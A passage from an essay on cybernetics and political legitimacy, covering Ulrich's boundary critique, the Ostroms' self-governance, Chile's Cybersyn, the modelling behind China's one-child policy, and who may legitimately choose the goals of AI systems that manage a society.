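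A resident doesn't need her own traffic model to raise these points. She can say she isn't sure the figures include people on foot, and ask whether that means the scheme serves only drivers. Ulrich gives a similar example about a new farming method, and concludes that experts and lay people are equals in discussing boundary judgements. He is right that no expertise in traffic flow can show that drivers matter more than pedestrians. But people who are equals in an argument can still have very unequal power. A mayor elected by drivers might agree that the scheme serves them and see no reason to change it.

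Ulrich accepted this limit. His questions do not show which boundary is right, and he wrote that only democratic institutions can settle which one to act on. He also admitted that choosing whom to consult is itself a boundary judgement. So the method works best where residents can already use elections, newspapers or courts to make officials answer their questions, and it helps much less elsewhere.

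### Is a written target easier to contest?

Before the city bought its computers, an engineer may have set the lights by habit. He may also have favoured the main roads because he drove to work on one of them, but no document said so, and pedestrians would have had to work out his goal from years of waiting. Once the city writes "minimise the average journey time of cars", anyone can see that the goal counts only cars and object to it. The critics' charges therefore apply more strongly to many human officials than to a published algorithm.

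O'Reilly made a similar demand. The first of his rules for deciding whether to trust an algorithm is that its creators have made clear what outcome they seek. People could demand the same of the developers who choose an AI system's goals.

This is a good reply to the charge that feedback hides the choice of a target, provided the city publishes the target and objectors can get it changed. It is a weaker reply to another of Morozov's points, that hard-to-quantify values tend to lose to easily quantified ones. With the target on a public dashboard, residents might argue for years over whether cars should take 19 or 20 minutes and never discuss the street's value as a place to sit and talk, because nobody has a figure for it.

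### The Ostroms: the governed change the rules

The American political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom used cybernetics to explain how people can govern themselves. Elinor Ostrom won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009 for her work on shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems, whose users often make their own rules instead of waiting for a government to impose them. *The Ostroms on self-governance* (Lewis and Aligica, 2024) traces part of the Ostroms' thinking to Ross Ashby, with whom Vincent Ostrom had long conversations at a research centre at Stanford in 1955 and 1956.

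They took from Ashby the idea that a regulator needs as much variety as the thing it regulates. Fisheries differ in their fish, currents and boats, so a single national rule will suit few of them, and local people who can experiment are more likely to find rules that work. They also took up his claim that a machine cannot reorganise itself. His example was an autopilot wired backwards, so that each correction pushes the aircraft further off course until something outside the autopilot reverses the connection.

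The Ostroms' answer was to put rules in layers. Operational rules govern daily conduct, such as how many nets a boat may set. Collective-choice rules govern how people change the operational rules, for instance by a vote each spring. Constitutional rules govern who takes part in collective choice and how. People can use each layer to correct the one below it. Someone outside a machine must supply its top layer, but in a fishing village the people who fish under the rules may also revise the constitution.

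Lewis and Aligica call this arrangement second-order feedback, in the engineer's sense of a loop that adjusts another loop. But here the outer loops consist of people who can say what they want and be asked to justify it, as von Foerster and Pask wanted. This makes the arrangement a much better reply to Morozov than an algorithm that tunes itself. The rules give a fisherman who dislikes the target a place to argue for another one, rather than treating him as a disturbance. In the city, the timing of the lights is operational, the council's vote on what to minimise is collective choice, and the rule about who may vote for the council is constitutional. That rule gives a vote to residents who never drive but not to commuters who use the city's roads and live outside it.

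The Ostroms preferred what they called polycentric government, with many formally independent centres of decision. When one body ignores people, they can turn to another. Elinor Ostrom claimed only that such systems are more likely to correct themselves, and she conceded that opportunists can take over any institution. She had strong evidence that users of a shared resource can sometimes govern it well. This doesn't show that a nation can do so by the same means, since fishermen in one bay can watch one another's boats and all depend on the same fish.

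### Davies and the question of power

Dan Davies, a British economist and writer, has tried to revive management cybernetics, the application of these ideas to companies and public bodies. His book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) describes "accountability sinks", arrangements in which people affected by a decision cannot reach anyone with the authority to change it. For example, an airline employee at the desk may only be able to repeat the company's policy to a passenger. Davies wants better channels for getting information from the people affected to managers who can act on it.

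The political scientist Margaret Levi welcomed this work but thought it neglected politics and power. In the Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback*, she writes that Davies is committed to the interests and knowledge of users and consumers, and expects to serve them mainly by improving the feedback loop to increase management's capacity. She thinks powerful people can distort or ignore such a loop, however good its information is.

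Levi's case is the Colorado River. After the Homestead Act of 1862, the federal government gave settlers in the dry Southwest plots that would have supported a family in the wetter Midwest. Most settlers failed, and wealthier farmers accumulated the land. In 1922 the states of the basin agreed to a compact on water rights that excluded Mexico. Powerful farmers and cities then pressed for expensive dams, and the authorities ignored small farmers, weaker states and indigenous peoples. Levi allows that officials may at first have misunderstood groundwater science. But the agencies still did not respond when the science improved and the harm became visible.

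Davies could reply that this is an enormous accountability sink. That description may fit, but it doesn't explain what would make the agencies listen. Carrying a small farmer's complaint to the top achieves little if the person there owes his position to large farmers. Levi adds that managers need some way of choosing between conflicting messages. Cities and farms can both accurately report that they need more water, but those reports don't determine whose needs should come first.

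The river is also a hard case for the Ostroms. It had many centres of decision, including several states and at least two federal agencies, and their rivalry undermined conservation. Anyone absent when the parties wrote the 1922 compact had little influence at the layers below. Layers of feedback let people change the rules they live under only if those who write the top layer count them among the governed.

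### Where von Foerster is too individualist

The critics share von Foerster's distrust of people who claim to have had no choice, such as Habermas's minister, who presents a decision about wages as a technical necessity. Ulrich similarly wrote of boundary judgements that appear when "the mask of objectivity and rationality slips".

By the critics' standards, though, von Foerster expected too much from individuals. If every engineer in the city's traffic department followed his advice, admitted that she had picked the average for cars and took full responsibility for it, the pedestrians would still wait just as long. Ulrich distinguished a reflective use of his questions, in which people examine their own boundary judgements, from an emancipatory use, in which they challenge somebody who won't. Von Foerster's ethics covers the reflective use but gives pedestrians no comparable tool for challenging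 an official who doesn't want to reflect. Ulrich and Reynolds also write that their method takes the point of view of an agent, not an observer, which brings it close to Krippendorff's participant. Habermas would have added that nobody can settle a norm alone, however sincerely, because a norm binds people only when they recognise it together.

Von Foerster did value dialogue, and the critics' institutions need the kind of people he hoped for, who take responsibility for their choices. A councillor can excuse her decision by pointing to the majority vote, even though she cast one of the votes, just as an engineer can by pointing to the average.

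## Can ends be kept apart from means? Chile and China

The engineer's view depends on somebody fixing the goal before engineers build a regulator to reach it. Ashby's table of outcomes shows that this order is logically possible, since one regulator can aim at any of several outcomes equally well. The other three views suggest that the order is often not followed in practice. The people who build a regulator may also shape its goal when they choose what to measure, whom to ask and what the regulator can do.

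Both sides accept that means can rule out some goals, but they disagree about whether a regulator's instruments, models and staff also favour some of the goals that remain. One way to test this is to compare what a government first asked for with what its regulator ended up pursuing. Chile's government used cybernetic methods to run state industry from 1971 to 1973, and China's leaders drew on them between 1978 and 1980 when they limited most couples to one child.

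### A nervous system for Chilean industry

The socialist Salvador Allende became Chile's president in November 1970 with 37% of the vote. By the end of 1971, his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies, according to historian Eden Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006). The state development agency, CORFO, had to run them, often through government-appointed managers called interventors, some of whom were unqualified. In July 1971, Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer in CORFO's senior management, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and friend of von Foerster, to ask how cybernetics could help.

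Beer thought that governments steered their economies using very old data. In *Brain of the Firm*, he put the average delay at about nine months. A thermostat with that delay would run the furnace in July because the house had been cold in October. In November 1971, he and a small Chilean team took eight days to draw up a plan for regulating industry from daily figures. They named it Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". The second edition of *Brain of the Firm* includes Beer's own history of the project. Maturana sometimes advised Beer on theory, and he and Varela gave the team a few unofficial lectures.

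The team could use only one mainframe computer, but it found 400 telex machines that the previous government had bought and never installed, as Medina relates in *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from her 2011 book. These machines send typed messages over telephone lines or radio links. Each firm would telex a few figures to Santiago every day, and the computer would check them for signs of trouble.

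Many of these figures compared a plant with what it could have produced. Suppose a mill weaves 8,000 metres of cloth a day. It could weave 10,000 with its present machines, which Beer called its capability, and 12,500 if it got rid of a bottleneck in the dyeing shop, which he called its potentiality. Then:

productivity = actual output ÷ capability = 8,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.8

latency = capability ÷ potentiality = 10,000 ÷ 12,500 = 0.8

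performance = productivity × latency = 0.64

Ratios like these let a manager compare a mill with a cement works, but they leave out what a plant makes and who gets it. A mill that weaves cloth for expensive suits can score the same 0.64 as one that weaves cloth for school uniforms, though a socialist government would presumably prefer the uniforms.

If the mill's score fell, a program would estimate whether the fall was temporary or the start of a trend. A serious fall would trigger a warning, which Beer called "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. At first only the mill's interventor would receive it. If he didn't solve the problem within a set time, the warning would go to the textile committee, then to CORFO's management. Engineers set the time limit for each firm. Beer called setting these limits "designing freedom", because a firm with a longer limit had more time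 to solve its problems without interference.

Cybersyn also included a simulator, where officials could test economic policies, and an operations room with seven chairs in a circle and screens around them. The room had large buttons instead of keyboards because Beer assumed the men who sat there could not type. He hoped workers' committees would eventually use the room too.

### Who sits at the top level?

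Beer based the design on what he called the viable system model. He thought that any organisation able to survive has the same five levels of control, which he had worked out from the human nervous system. In a nationalised firm they would be:

1. the individual plants, which do the work and largely run themselves
2. a channel that carries information between the plants and up to the director of operations
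3. the director of operations, who keeps the plants working together from day to day
4. a development office, which studies the outside world and plans ahead
5. the chief executive, who decides the firm's direction and how much it must produce.

The same five levels repeat at every scale. A plant has its own five, and the firm belongs to the first level of its industry. In Beer's plan for the whole state, the fifth level was the President of the Republic.

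Beer explained all this to Allende at the presidential palace on 12 November 1971. Allende had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. He insisted that the system should be decentralising, worker-participative and anti-bureaucratic. When Beer was about to say that the fifth level was the president, Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people).

Allende's remark renamed the top level but did not give the people a way to use it. He could claim to speak for them because he had won an election, though nearly two-thirds of voters had preferred somebody else, and Medina notes that he often equated his own leadership with the rule of the people. To set the goals themselves, the people needed a way to tell the system what to pursue. They could already do this through elections every few years, and the five levels gave them no other way.

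### What the workers decided

Engineers chose most of what Cybersyn measured. Medina reports that operations researchers visited the plants, met workers and managers, selected about five critical variables in each plant, and turned them into flow charts and computer code.

Beer's account gives workers a larger part. He wrote that each plant needed ten or a dozen indices, and that the teams would agree the figures for capability and potentiality with the plant's management. By then, the management was usually a workers' committee. A factory could also add any index without revealing what it measured, and the computer would monitor it too. This would have let people inside a plant regulate something for their own purposes, as Pask wanted. But Beer reports this as an instruction to the teams, which is weaker evidence than a report of a factory doing it.

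In practice, the plants had less autonomy than Beer had planned. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office processed the numbers every afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the interventors. This left firms no time to deal with their own problems before CORFO heard about them.

Here the means seem to have altered the end. With one computer in the capital and a direct line to CORFO, central supervision was the easiest option. But the equipment did not force this result, because the same network could have carried the warnings to the plants first. The goal was also unclear from the start, and when a goal-setter wants two conflicting things, the engineers' daily habits can decide which he gets. Allende had asked Beer for a decentralising system, but he also said that his government would always be "in favour of a centralised economy".

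Workers had a much greater effect on policy outside the system. Fewer than a quarter of the firms the state took over in Allende's first year were on the government's list. Workers sometimes seized factories against the president's explicit wishes, and so helped decide which firms Cybersyn would have to regulate.

Beer had long wanted to measure social unease, and the best measure he could find for the system was the number of employees on the payroll divided by the number present. If 450 out of 500 turn up, the ratio is 1.11, whether the other fifty have flu, are queuing for bread or are at a meeting to get rid of the interventor. The workers at the meeting want to change who runs the plant, but a manager in Santiago would see only a rise in absenteeism.

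### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 thousands of truck owners began a national strike meant to stop the economy and prepare the way for a coup. The government used the telex network to keep essential goods moving. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day about where fuel and raw materials were needed, where the government's trucks were and which roads were blocked. A reader's comment below Munger's *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer* (2023) quotes Gustavo Silva, a CORFO official, as saying that the network helped to organise deliveries with only about 200 trucks while some 40,000 drivers were on strike.

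The strike is good evidence for the engineer's view. The government switched the network from monitoring production to keeping itself in power, and the machines worked as well for the new goal as for the old one. A critic could reply that the truck owners objected to the government's goals, and that the officials reading the telexes treated this objection as a problem of blocked roads, as Morozov would expect of a regulator. But these strikers wanted to bring down an elected government, and it is hard to blame officials for getting supplies past them.

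Flores and Beer drew opposite lessons. Flores decided that Cybersyn could not cope with inflation, the lack of foreign credit or the threat of a coup, and could not change the structure of Chilean society. Beer wanted to build more socialism into Cybersyn. He now insisted that workers should control the system and recommended that they design the models of their factories, because nobody was better qualified to model a factory than "the man whose life is spent working in it".

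He was right, but the project was already a year old. Allende had asked for worker participation at the start, and Beer said that he had always intended it. Yet the engineers had gone ahead without having workers model their own plants. They had four and a half months to finish the first stage, and choosing five variables themselves was quicker than meeting to discuss them. The stated goal had not changed, but the schedule favoured the parts that engineers could deliver by themselves.

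Beer also planned a scheme called Cyberfolk to link the public more directly to the government. People watching a political broadcast would turn a dial on a meter to show how happy or unhappy they were, and the combined reading would appear in the studio. The government never introduced the meters. A falling reading would have shown a minister that viewers were becoming less happy, but not whether they wanted higher wages, cheaper bread or a different president. People could have used the dial only to react to what somebody else had proposed, so they would still have needed parties, unions and newspapers to make proposals of their own.

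By May 1973 the team had connected more than 100 nationalised industries, or 26.7% of the total. Allende visited a prototype of the operations room, but it never went into operation. The telex network was the only part of Cybersyn that his government used regularly. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew him and ended the project.

### Ulrich's critique and Beer's defence

Werner Ulrich, who later wrote the twelve boundary questions, attacked Cybersyn in "A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason" (1981). He argued that Beer had designed a tool for managers and mistaken it for a design for a society. Ulrich called the result purposive because plants could choose how to reach a target, but the model gave the people in them no way to debate what industry was for. A tyrant could use the same five levels, so anything democratic about the project came from Allende's politics, not Beer's model.

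Beer's own history of the project contains a good defence of his intentions. He called scientific neutrality bogus, said he could have left Chile at any time, and held himself accountable for his part. He also denied wanting to centralise the economy. He would have preferred a small computer in every factory, but Chile could not afford them, so the factories had to share the machines in Santiago. On this account, the project's faults came from poverty and haste, and Ulrich was judging a system that had lasted less than two years.

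This rebuts the claim that Beer secretly wanted central control, but it doesn't answer Ulrich's criticism. A small computer in every mill would still have calculated how close the mill came to its potential output, without bringing anyone closer to discussing suits and school uniforms. To his credit, Beer took responsibility, as von Foerster said people should, but Chilean workers had no way to hold him to it.

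Morozov returned to Cybersyn in a 2023 podcast series and found a similar technological design behind Operation Condor, through which South America's military dictatorships hunted down their opponents. Figueroa (2023), in *The Political Sins of Cybernetics*, concludes from the comparison that the same technology can serve completely different political goals. An engineer would say that keeping ends apart from means requires this flexibility, while Ulrich would see it as the reason to worry.

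They are both right about telex machines, which can carry an order for flour as easily as a list of people to arrest. Cybersyn's index of performance was less neutral. A government could use it to pursue any goal that required more output, but not to find out whether a factory was making the wrong thing.

### China: population as a control problem

The Chinese state had tried to regulate births long before anyone applied control theory to them. The political scientist Tyrene White (2016) dates the state's claim to authority over births to the 1950s in *China's Population Policy In Historical Context*. By the early 1970s officials had quotas for births as well as for grain and steel. They pressed people to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. The average number of children per woman fell from nearly six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade.

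Deng Xiaoping became China's dominant leader in 1978, and his government aimed to raise national output to $1,000 per head by the year 2000. A country can raise output per head by producing more or by having fewer people. An output of $1.2 trillion comes to $1,000 each for 1.2 billion people but $800 each for 1.5 billion. This calculation counts people as consumers and ignores that they also work, so it makes a prevented birth look like economic growth. In 1979 a group of leading scientists announced that China had to keep its population within 1.2 billion to meet the target.

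The best known of them was Song Jian, a missile scientist trained in the Soviet Union. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a specialist in cybernetics and a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. Qian had written a textbook, *Engineering Cybernetics*.

An engineer who guides a missile works with its state (where it is and how fast it is moving), a control (such as the angle of a fin) and a target. Song and his colleagues described a country in the same way. The state was the number of people of each age, and the control was the average number of children per woman. In a slightly simplified form, their equation for births was:

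births in year t = β(t) × ∫ k(r) h(r) p(r,t) dr

Here p(r,t) is the number of people aged r in year t, k(r) is the proportion of them who are women, and h(r) describes how childbearing is spread over a woman's life. β(t) is the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at that year's rates. The population's age structure determines p, and k and h change slowly, so β is the only quantity left for a planner to set. The planner can work out which value of β will bring the population to a chosen size by a chosen year.

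Most demographers would accept the equation. The unusual step was to treat β as something the government could set, like the angle of a fin. Couples decide whether to have another child for their own reasons, which are not represented in the equation.

### Where the one-child figure came from

A much cruder model shows how the argument worked. Take a country of a billion people, with 550 million aged under 25, 300 million aged 25 to 49, and 150 million aged 50 to 74, which is roughly the shape of China's population in 1980. Assume that everyone lives to 75, that half of all people are women, and that each generation has its children over the 25 years after it is counted as the youngest group. The total population, in millions, is then:

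| Children per woman | 1980 | 2005 | 2030 | 2055 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,650 | 1,650 | 1,650 |
| **1.5** | 1,000 | 1,263 | 1,272 | 954 | 715 |
| **1** | 1,000 | 1,125 | 963 | 481 | 241 |

With two children per woman, each couple only replaces itself, yet the population still grows by 65% because so many young people have not yet had children. China's leaders had good reason to want this information. In an open letter to Party members in September 1980, they defended the new policy by warning that the population could otherwise reach 1.5 billion by the end of the century.

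But the planner needs a target to choose a row from the table. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports that Song's group claimed China's optimal population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, and that only a birth rate closer to one child per woman than to two would achieve it. In the crude model, too, even 1.5 children per woman leaves slightly more than 700 million people. A target of one billion would have allowed about 1.7 children per woman, and a target of 1.65 billion would have allowed two.

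So the conclusion depended mostly on the figure of 700 million. The group reached it by estimating the food, water and other resources China would have in a century, and how many people those resources could support at a good standard of living. Nobody in 1980 could forecast the harvest of 2080 with any confidence, and even a perfect forecast would not have settled how well people ought to live. If the same resources allowed 700 million people a certain diet, they would allow a billion people a diet 30% smaller. Some parents might have accepted that in exchange for a second child, but the word "optimal" made it sound as if there were no such choice.

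### Did the numbers close the debate?

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has done most to establish Song's part in the decision. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that he borrowed ideas from the Club of Rome, a group known for its forecasts of worldwide collapse, and modified them "boldly and arbitrarily". In her account, he used them to redefine China's population problem and persuade the leaders that his solution was "the only way out". Her earlier article, *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003), traced the policy's core ideas to Western science and not, as commonly believed, to a repressive communist regime. The publisher's summary of her book *Just One Child* (2008) makes the stronger claim that aerospace engineers "hijacked" policymaking and treated people like missiles.

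Some people disagreed at the time. Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a Party school in Shanxi province, thought couples should be allowed two children. He objected to the one-child plan in key meetings and lost, according to a Marketplace (2010) article on Greenhalgh's work. Song's data were flimsy, but he had computers and powerful friends. A critic without a computer could argue that villagers needed sons to support them in old age, but could not produce a competing population projection for 2080.

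Other historians give Song less weight. Whyte, Wang and Cai accept much of Greenhalgh's account and call the group's projections pseudo-scientific. But they point out that the leaders had begun to consider a one-child rule in 1978, before Song's projections appeared, because they were looking for any way to raise income per head. In their view, the projections gave the rule a scientific-sounding justification. White agrees that the scientists persuaded Deng, but she sees the policy as the culmination of thirty years of birth planning and argues that the state could not have enforced it without the machinery of the 1970s.

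These accounts can be reconciled. Greenhalgh herself says that the new "scientific decision-making" broke a political deadlock, which implies that the leaders already wanted stronger limits but had not agreed on them. Song most likely helped the one-child rule prevail over the alternatives rather than giving the leaders the idea.

In all of these versions, the government depoliticized a choice by presenting it as a calculation. They differ on whether the goal was set before the science was used. If the leaders had firmly decided on one child by 1978, they set the goal first and used the science as an excuse, much as Wiener's gadget worshippers use a machine. If the projections made the difference, the apparatus helped determine the goal.

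The birth-planning bureaucracy is weaker evidence for the second possibility than it seems. A government without clinics, birth permits and officials in every village would hardly have considered a one-child rule, so the means made the goal possible. But the same officials could have enforced a two-child rule, and had done something close to that for years. A two-child limit with longer gaps between births could also have brought China close to replacement-level fertility, according to 1985 research cited by Whyte, Wang and Cai. Two children per family looked like failure because of the target for 2080, not because of what the bureaucracy could enforce.

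### What happened to people who objected

Villagers could not object in meetings, so they resisted in other ways. Rural parents relied on a son, because a daughter usually joined her husband's family when she married. White describes women who left their villages until they had given birth, families who bribed officials for a permit, and others who attacked or killed the people enforcing the rules. Some parents killed newborn daughters so that they could try again for a son.

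The government at first pushed harder, launching a sterilisation campaign in late 1982. In 1983 medical staff carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions. In 1984 the government made one concession and began to let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. By then it had good evidence of why people resisted, but it had gained that evidence through a policy that did terrible harm, and it could have learned much of it from Liang without that harm.

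Later, under the "one-veto rule", an official who missed the birth target could lose a promotion or even his post, however well the local economy was doing. The limit on births had begun as a means of raising income per head, but for such an official it now came before income. National leaders did not end the one-child policy until 2015 (*Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals*, 2025).

It is unclear how well the policy worked even as regulation. At least 70% of the fall in fertility since 1970 took place before the policy began, and Whyte, Wang and Cai attribute most of the later fall to economic development. They dismiss the official claim that the policy prevented 400 million births. The demographer Daniel Goodkind (2019), in a *Formal comment* on another study, argues that such critics compare China with the wrong countries and so underestimate the effect of half a century of birth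 limits. His point concerns the whole programme since the 1970s, so it could be correct even if the one-child rule added little. Even if the rule did prevent a great many births, this would show that officials had moved β without showing that 700 million was the right number of people.

### Chile and China compared

| | Chile | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the variables?** | Engineers chose the production figures. Managers or workers' committees were supposed to agree the values used to judge them. | Party leaders chose income per head. Song's group chose a population for 2080 and treated the birth rate as the control. |
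| **Who could object?** | Workers, voters, opposition parties and newspapers, almost entirely outside Cybersyn. | A few specialists and officials beforehand. Villagers could only evade or resist the policy afterwards. |
| **What happened to objections?** | Beer proposed more control by workers. The government worked around the truck owners' strike, and a coup ended the project. | Liang lost the argument. Officials met resistance with force in 1983 and with exceptions from 1984. |

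Both countries' models left out something important. The Chilean engineers had no measure of whether a plant made useful things, and Song's group had no term for what parents wanted. The Chilean omission did little harm, partly because the system was small and short-lived, and partly because Chileans could strike, vote and occupy factories whatever the computer reported. A Chinese woman who became pregnant without a permit had no comparable protection. This difference in harm was due much more to political institutions than to cybernetics.

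Some parts of a regulator also seem easier to separate from its goal than others. The Chilean government could turn its telex network to a new purpose within weeks. An index of output suited many purposes but favoured production over other things a socialist might want from a factory. The "optimal" population was itself a goal, although its proposers described it as a finding. The engineer's view therefore works best for channels and machines, and needs more care with measures and models. An engineer can accept this, provided someone asks the client about the measures as well as the target. In China the clients were the country's leaders, and there is no sign that they would have wanted to be consulted about the diet of 2080, let alone to consult parents.

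The two cases refute the extreme positions. The strike shows that people can sometimes change an end while keeping the means, and Song's figure shows that experts can supply an end while appearing to supply only means. But two cases cannot show how often either happens. Chile and China also differed in wealth, politics and what they regulated. Both governments were committed to central planning before any cybernetician arrived, so neither case shows what a less centralised state would have done with the same tools.

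Full records of the leaders' meetings in 1979 and 1980 would provide better evidence about China. If they showed that those who had favoured two children changed their minds after seeing the projections, and gave the projections as their reason, Greenhalgh's account would be much stronger. If they showed that the leaders had settled on one child before seeing any projections, the engineer could treat the case as ordinary politics with a scientific excuse. Yicheng, a county in Shanxi, followed a two-child policy while most of the country did not. Its record can help to show whether the stricter target was necessary, though not why the leaders chose it.

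To settle the general dispute, researchers would need many regulators and a record of each one's goal from before it was built. They could ask public agencies to write down their goals in ordinary language, then check five years later whether staff were still pursuing them or had gradually turned to whatever they could measure. They could also let workers choose the variables in some randomly chosen plants and engineers choose them in the rest. If both groups ended up chasing output, the problem would be regulating by numbers at all, but if only the engineers' plants did, the problem would be who chose the numbers.

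## Who could legitimately choose the goals of an AI-managed order?

In Chile and China, officials still read the telexes and visited the villages themselves. In an AI-managed order, AI systems would do most of the monitoring and adjusting that officials, managers and markets do now. Suppose a country of ten million adults has gone this far. Its systems would need set points like these, with figures invented for the example:

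| What the systems regulate | Possible set point | What they adjust |
|---|---|---|
| **Employment** | Unemployment between 3% and 5% | Interest rates, public hiring, training places |
| **Emissions** | At most 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year | Fuel prices, permits, the mix of power stations |
| **Policing** | At most 200 burglaries a year per 100,000 people | Patrols, cameras, advice to judges on bail |
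| **Distribution of income** | The richest tenth receive at most six times as much as the poorest tenth | Taxes and cash payments |

People could reasonably want any of these numbers to be higher or lower. The systems would also need priorities for when they cannot reach every target at once, and those priorities are goals too. If a higher fuel price cuts emissions but closes a factory, somebody has to decide how many lost jobs to accept for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided.

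When nobody has settled who has legitimacy, the right to decide for others, the outcome usually depends on power.

### Two controllers in one room

Suppose it is 22 °C outdoors and each net kilowatt of heating or cooling shifts a room by 1 °C, so that:

room temperature = 22 + heating − cooling

One controller runs the cooler and is set to 20 °C, while the other runs the heater and is set to 24 °C. Each changes its power by 0.5 kW per hour for every degree of error, and both start from zero.

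At 22 °C each controller has an error of 2 degrees, so cooling and heating both rise by 1 kW an hour. They cancel out, so the room stays at 22 °C and the errors stay the same. After five hours the two machines are using 10 kW between them to keep the room at the temperature it would have with both off.

Suppose the heater can supply at most 5 kW and the cooler can reach 8 kW. Heating levels off at 5 kW, but cooling keeps rising as long as the room is warmer than 20 °C, and settles at 7 kW, because 22 + 5 − 7 = 20. The room is at the temperature the cooler's owner wanted, but the machines are using 12 kW to hold it there. Without the heater, 2 kW of cooling would have been enough. If the limits were swapped, the room would settle at 24 °C.

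Both controllers worked as their designers intended, and nobody had to argue that 20 °C was better than 24 °C. The capacity of the machines determined the goal. In the imagined country, one ministry's system might raise fuel prices to cut emissions while another's paid factories to keep burning fuel to protect jobs. The ministry with the larger budget would get its way, and taxpayers would pay for both. Settling who decides would stop the waste and give people somebody to complain to, though it would not show which target was right.

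### Why skill gives no right to choose

AI researchers call a system aligned when it pursues the goals or values it ought to pursue. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel pointed out that somebody has to select those values, and asked who has the right to do so. In his view, even someone who discovered the true moral theory could not convince everyone of it by evidence and argument, because people hold different and reasonable beliefs about how to live. Building the theory into powerful machines would therefore impose it on those who disagreed.

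The philosopher Seth Lazar explains in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) why good results are not enough. Suppose A governs B, C and D well. They are still exposed to whatever A decides tomorrow, so they are less free. They also rank below A and have no share in setting the terms on which they all live together. Good results can outweigh these objections, as when someone takes emergency powers during a flood. But if A could remove the objections without unreasonable sacrifice, by accepting rules and facing a vote, good results do not excuse A's refusal to do so.

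The best argument on the other side comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In Lazar's summary, Raz held that people have reason to obey the law insofar as it reliably guides them better than their own judgement of what they have most reason to do. People might seem to have the same reason to obey a system that managed the economy better than any parliament.

This argument works well for flood warnings and doses of medicine, where people already agree on what counts as doing better. It is weaker for set points, because choosing a set point means choosing what counts as doing better. Holding unemployment at 4% for ten years would show that a system could do it, but not that 4% was worth the trade-offs. Raz also accepted that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

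### Four tests of legitimacy

Political philosophers have proposed many conditions for a right to govern. Four of them are especially useful for judging who should choose set points.

**Authorization by those governed.** In the seventeenth century John Locke based the right to govern on the consent of the governed. Lazar holds that the authority to exercise power must come from the community subject to it, through democratic procedures. Gabriel adds that a vote can show that people have actually endorsed a principle, and that this endorsement makes the principle binding in a way that a good justification alone does not. Few citizens have individually consented to their state, so in practice authorization usually means that each citizen has an equal vote and is sometimes on the losing side.

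**Inclusion of those affected.** Medieval lawyers had a maxim that what touches all should be approved by all. Gabriel and Keeling's *A Matter of Principle* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI. They reject the proposals that AI should follow human intentions or should be helpful, honest and harmless, because these give too little guidance when a system affects several parties and don't adequately address the need to justify a system to the people its actions influence. They would instead align AI with principles that result from fair processes. Inclusion covers more people than authorization, because a country's emissions also affect foreigners, children and people not yet born, who cannot vote there and need somebody to speak for them.

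The American philosopher John Rawls held that a state may coerce citizens only under a constitution whose essentials they cannot reasonably reject. To judge that, people need to know the reasons for a decision and be able to dispute them. This is difficult with modern AI systems because even experts often cannot say why a system produced a particular result. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests partial substitutes. Whoever runs a system could publish its goals, send people a short statement of reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and offer them an impartial review.

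**Removability.** Karl Popper argued in 1945 that it matters less who rules than whether people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) similarly includes review, and possible dismissal for persistent misconduct, among the limits on power. By this test, people should be able to replace whoever sets the goals as well as change the goals themselves, though either may be hard once machines run most of the economy.

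Passing these tests is different from seeming legitimate. Abiri, like many sociologists, defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is rightful. He cites a study in which legal form alone made policies in China seem more legitimate, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts, and even when the policy was censorship of online speech. Such beliefs matter because people cooperate more readily with rulers they accept, but the censored writers still had little chance to challenge the policy.

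The tests also do not guarantee a decent goal. A majority could authorise a target for reducing burglary that the police meet by watching one minority day and night. Gabriel therefore looks to human rights as a limit that people from different traditions can accept for different reasons. He writes in a later essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that AI used in important institutions must also support citizens' rights and attend to the worst-off.

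Rights can rule out some set points, but they seldom determine which of the rest to adopt. A right not to be tortured, for example, does not help anyone choose between 3% and 5% unemployment. People agree less about more ambitious principles. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 AI ethics documents, the largest share of them written by companies. The survey found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant.

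### Developers

Somebody has to give an AI system its first goals, and its developers know better than anyone what it can do and how it is likely to fail. Gabriel accepts that how people build AI affects which values they can put into it, so a goal-setter who ignored the developers would make mistakes. Developers can also publish their principles. The American company Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written "constitution", and Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) credits this approach with making a system's principles easier for outsiders to examine and debate. People who dislike one company's principles can buy from another.

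People cannot always opt out of an AI-managed order. A customer can give up a chatbot, but a defendant cannot choose a different system to advise the judge on bail. Lazar gives the example of Northpointe, which made a program used in American courts to predict reoffending. If the company's chief executive prefers one definition of fairness to another, that preference affects thousands of cases in many places, although no voter or legislature chose it.

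Better procedures inside a company would not solve this problem. Facebook created an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. Lazar thinks that the board's decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that it has no right to govern because it exists by the company's decision. Abiri makes the same complaint about Anthropic's constitution. He thinks Anthropic is asking the public to trust a company with political choices.

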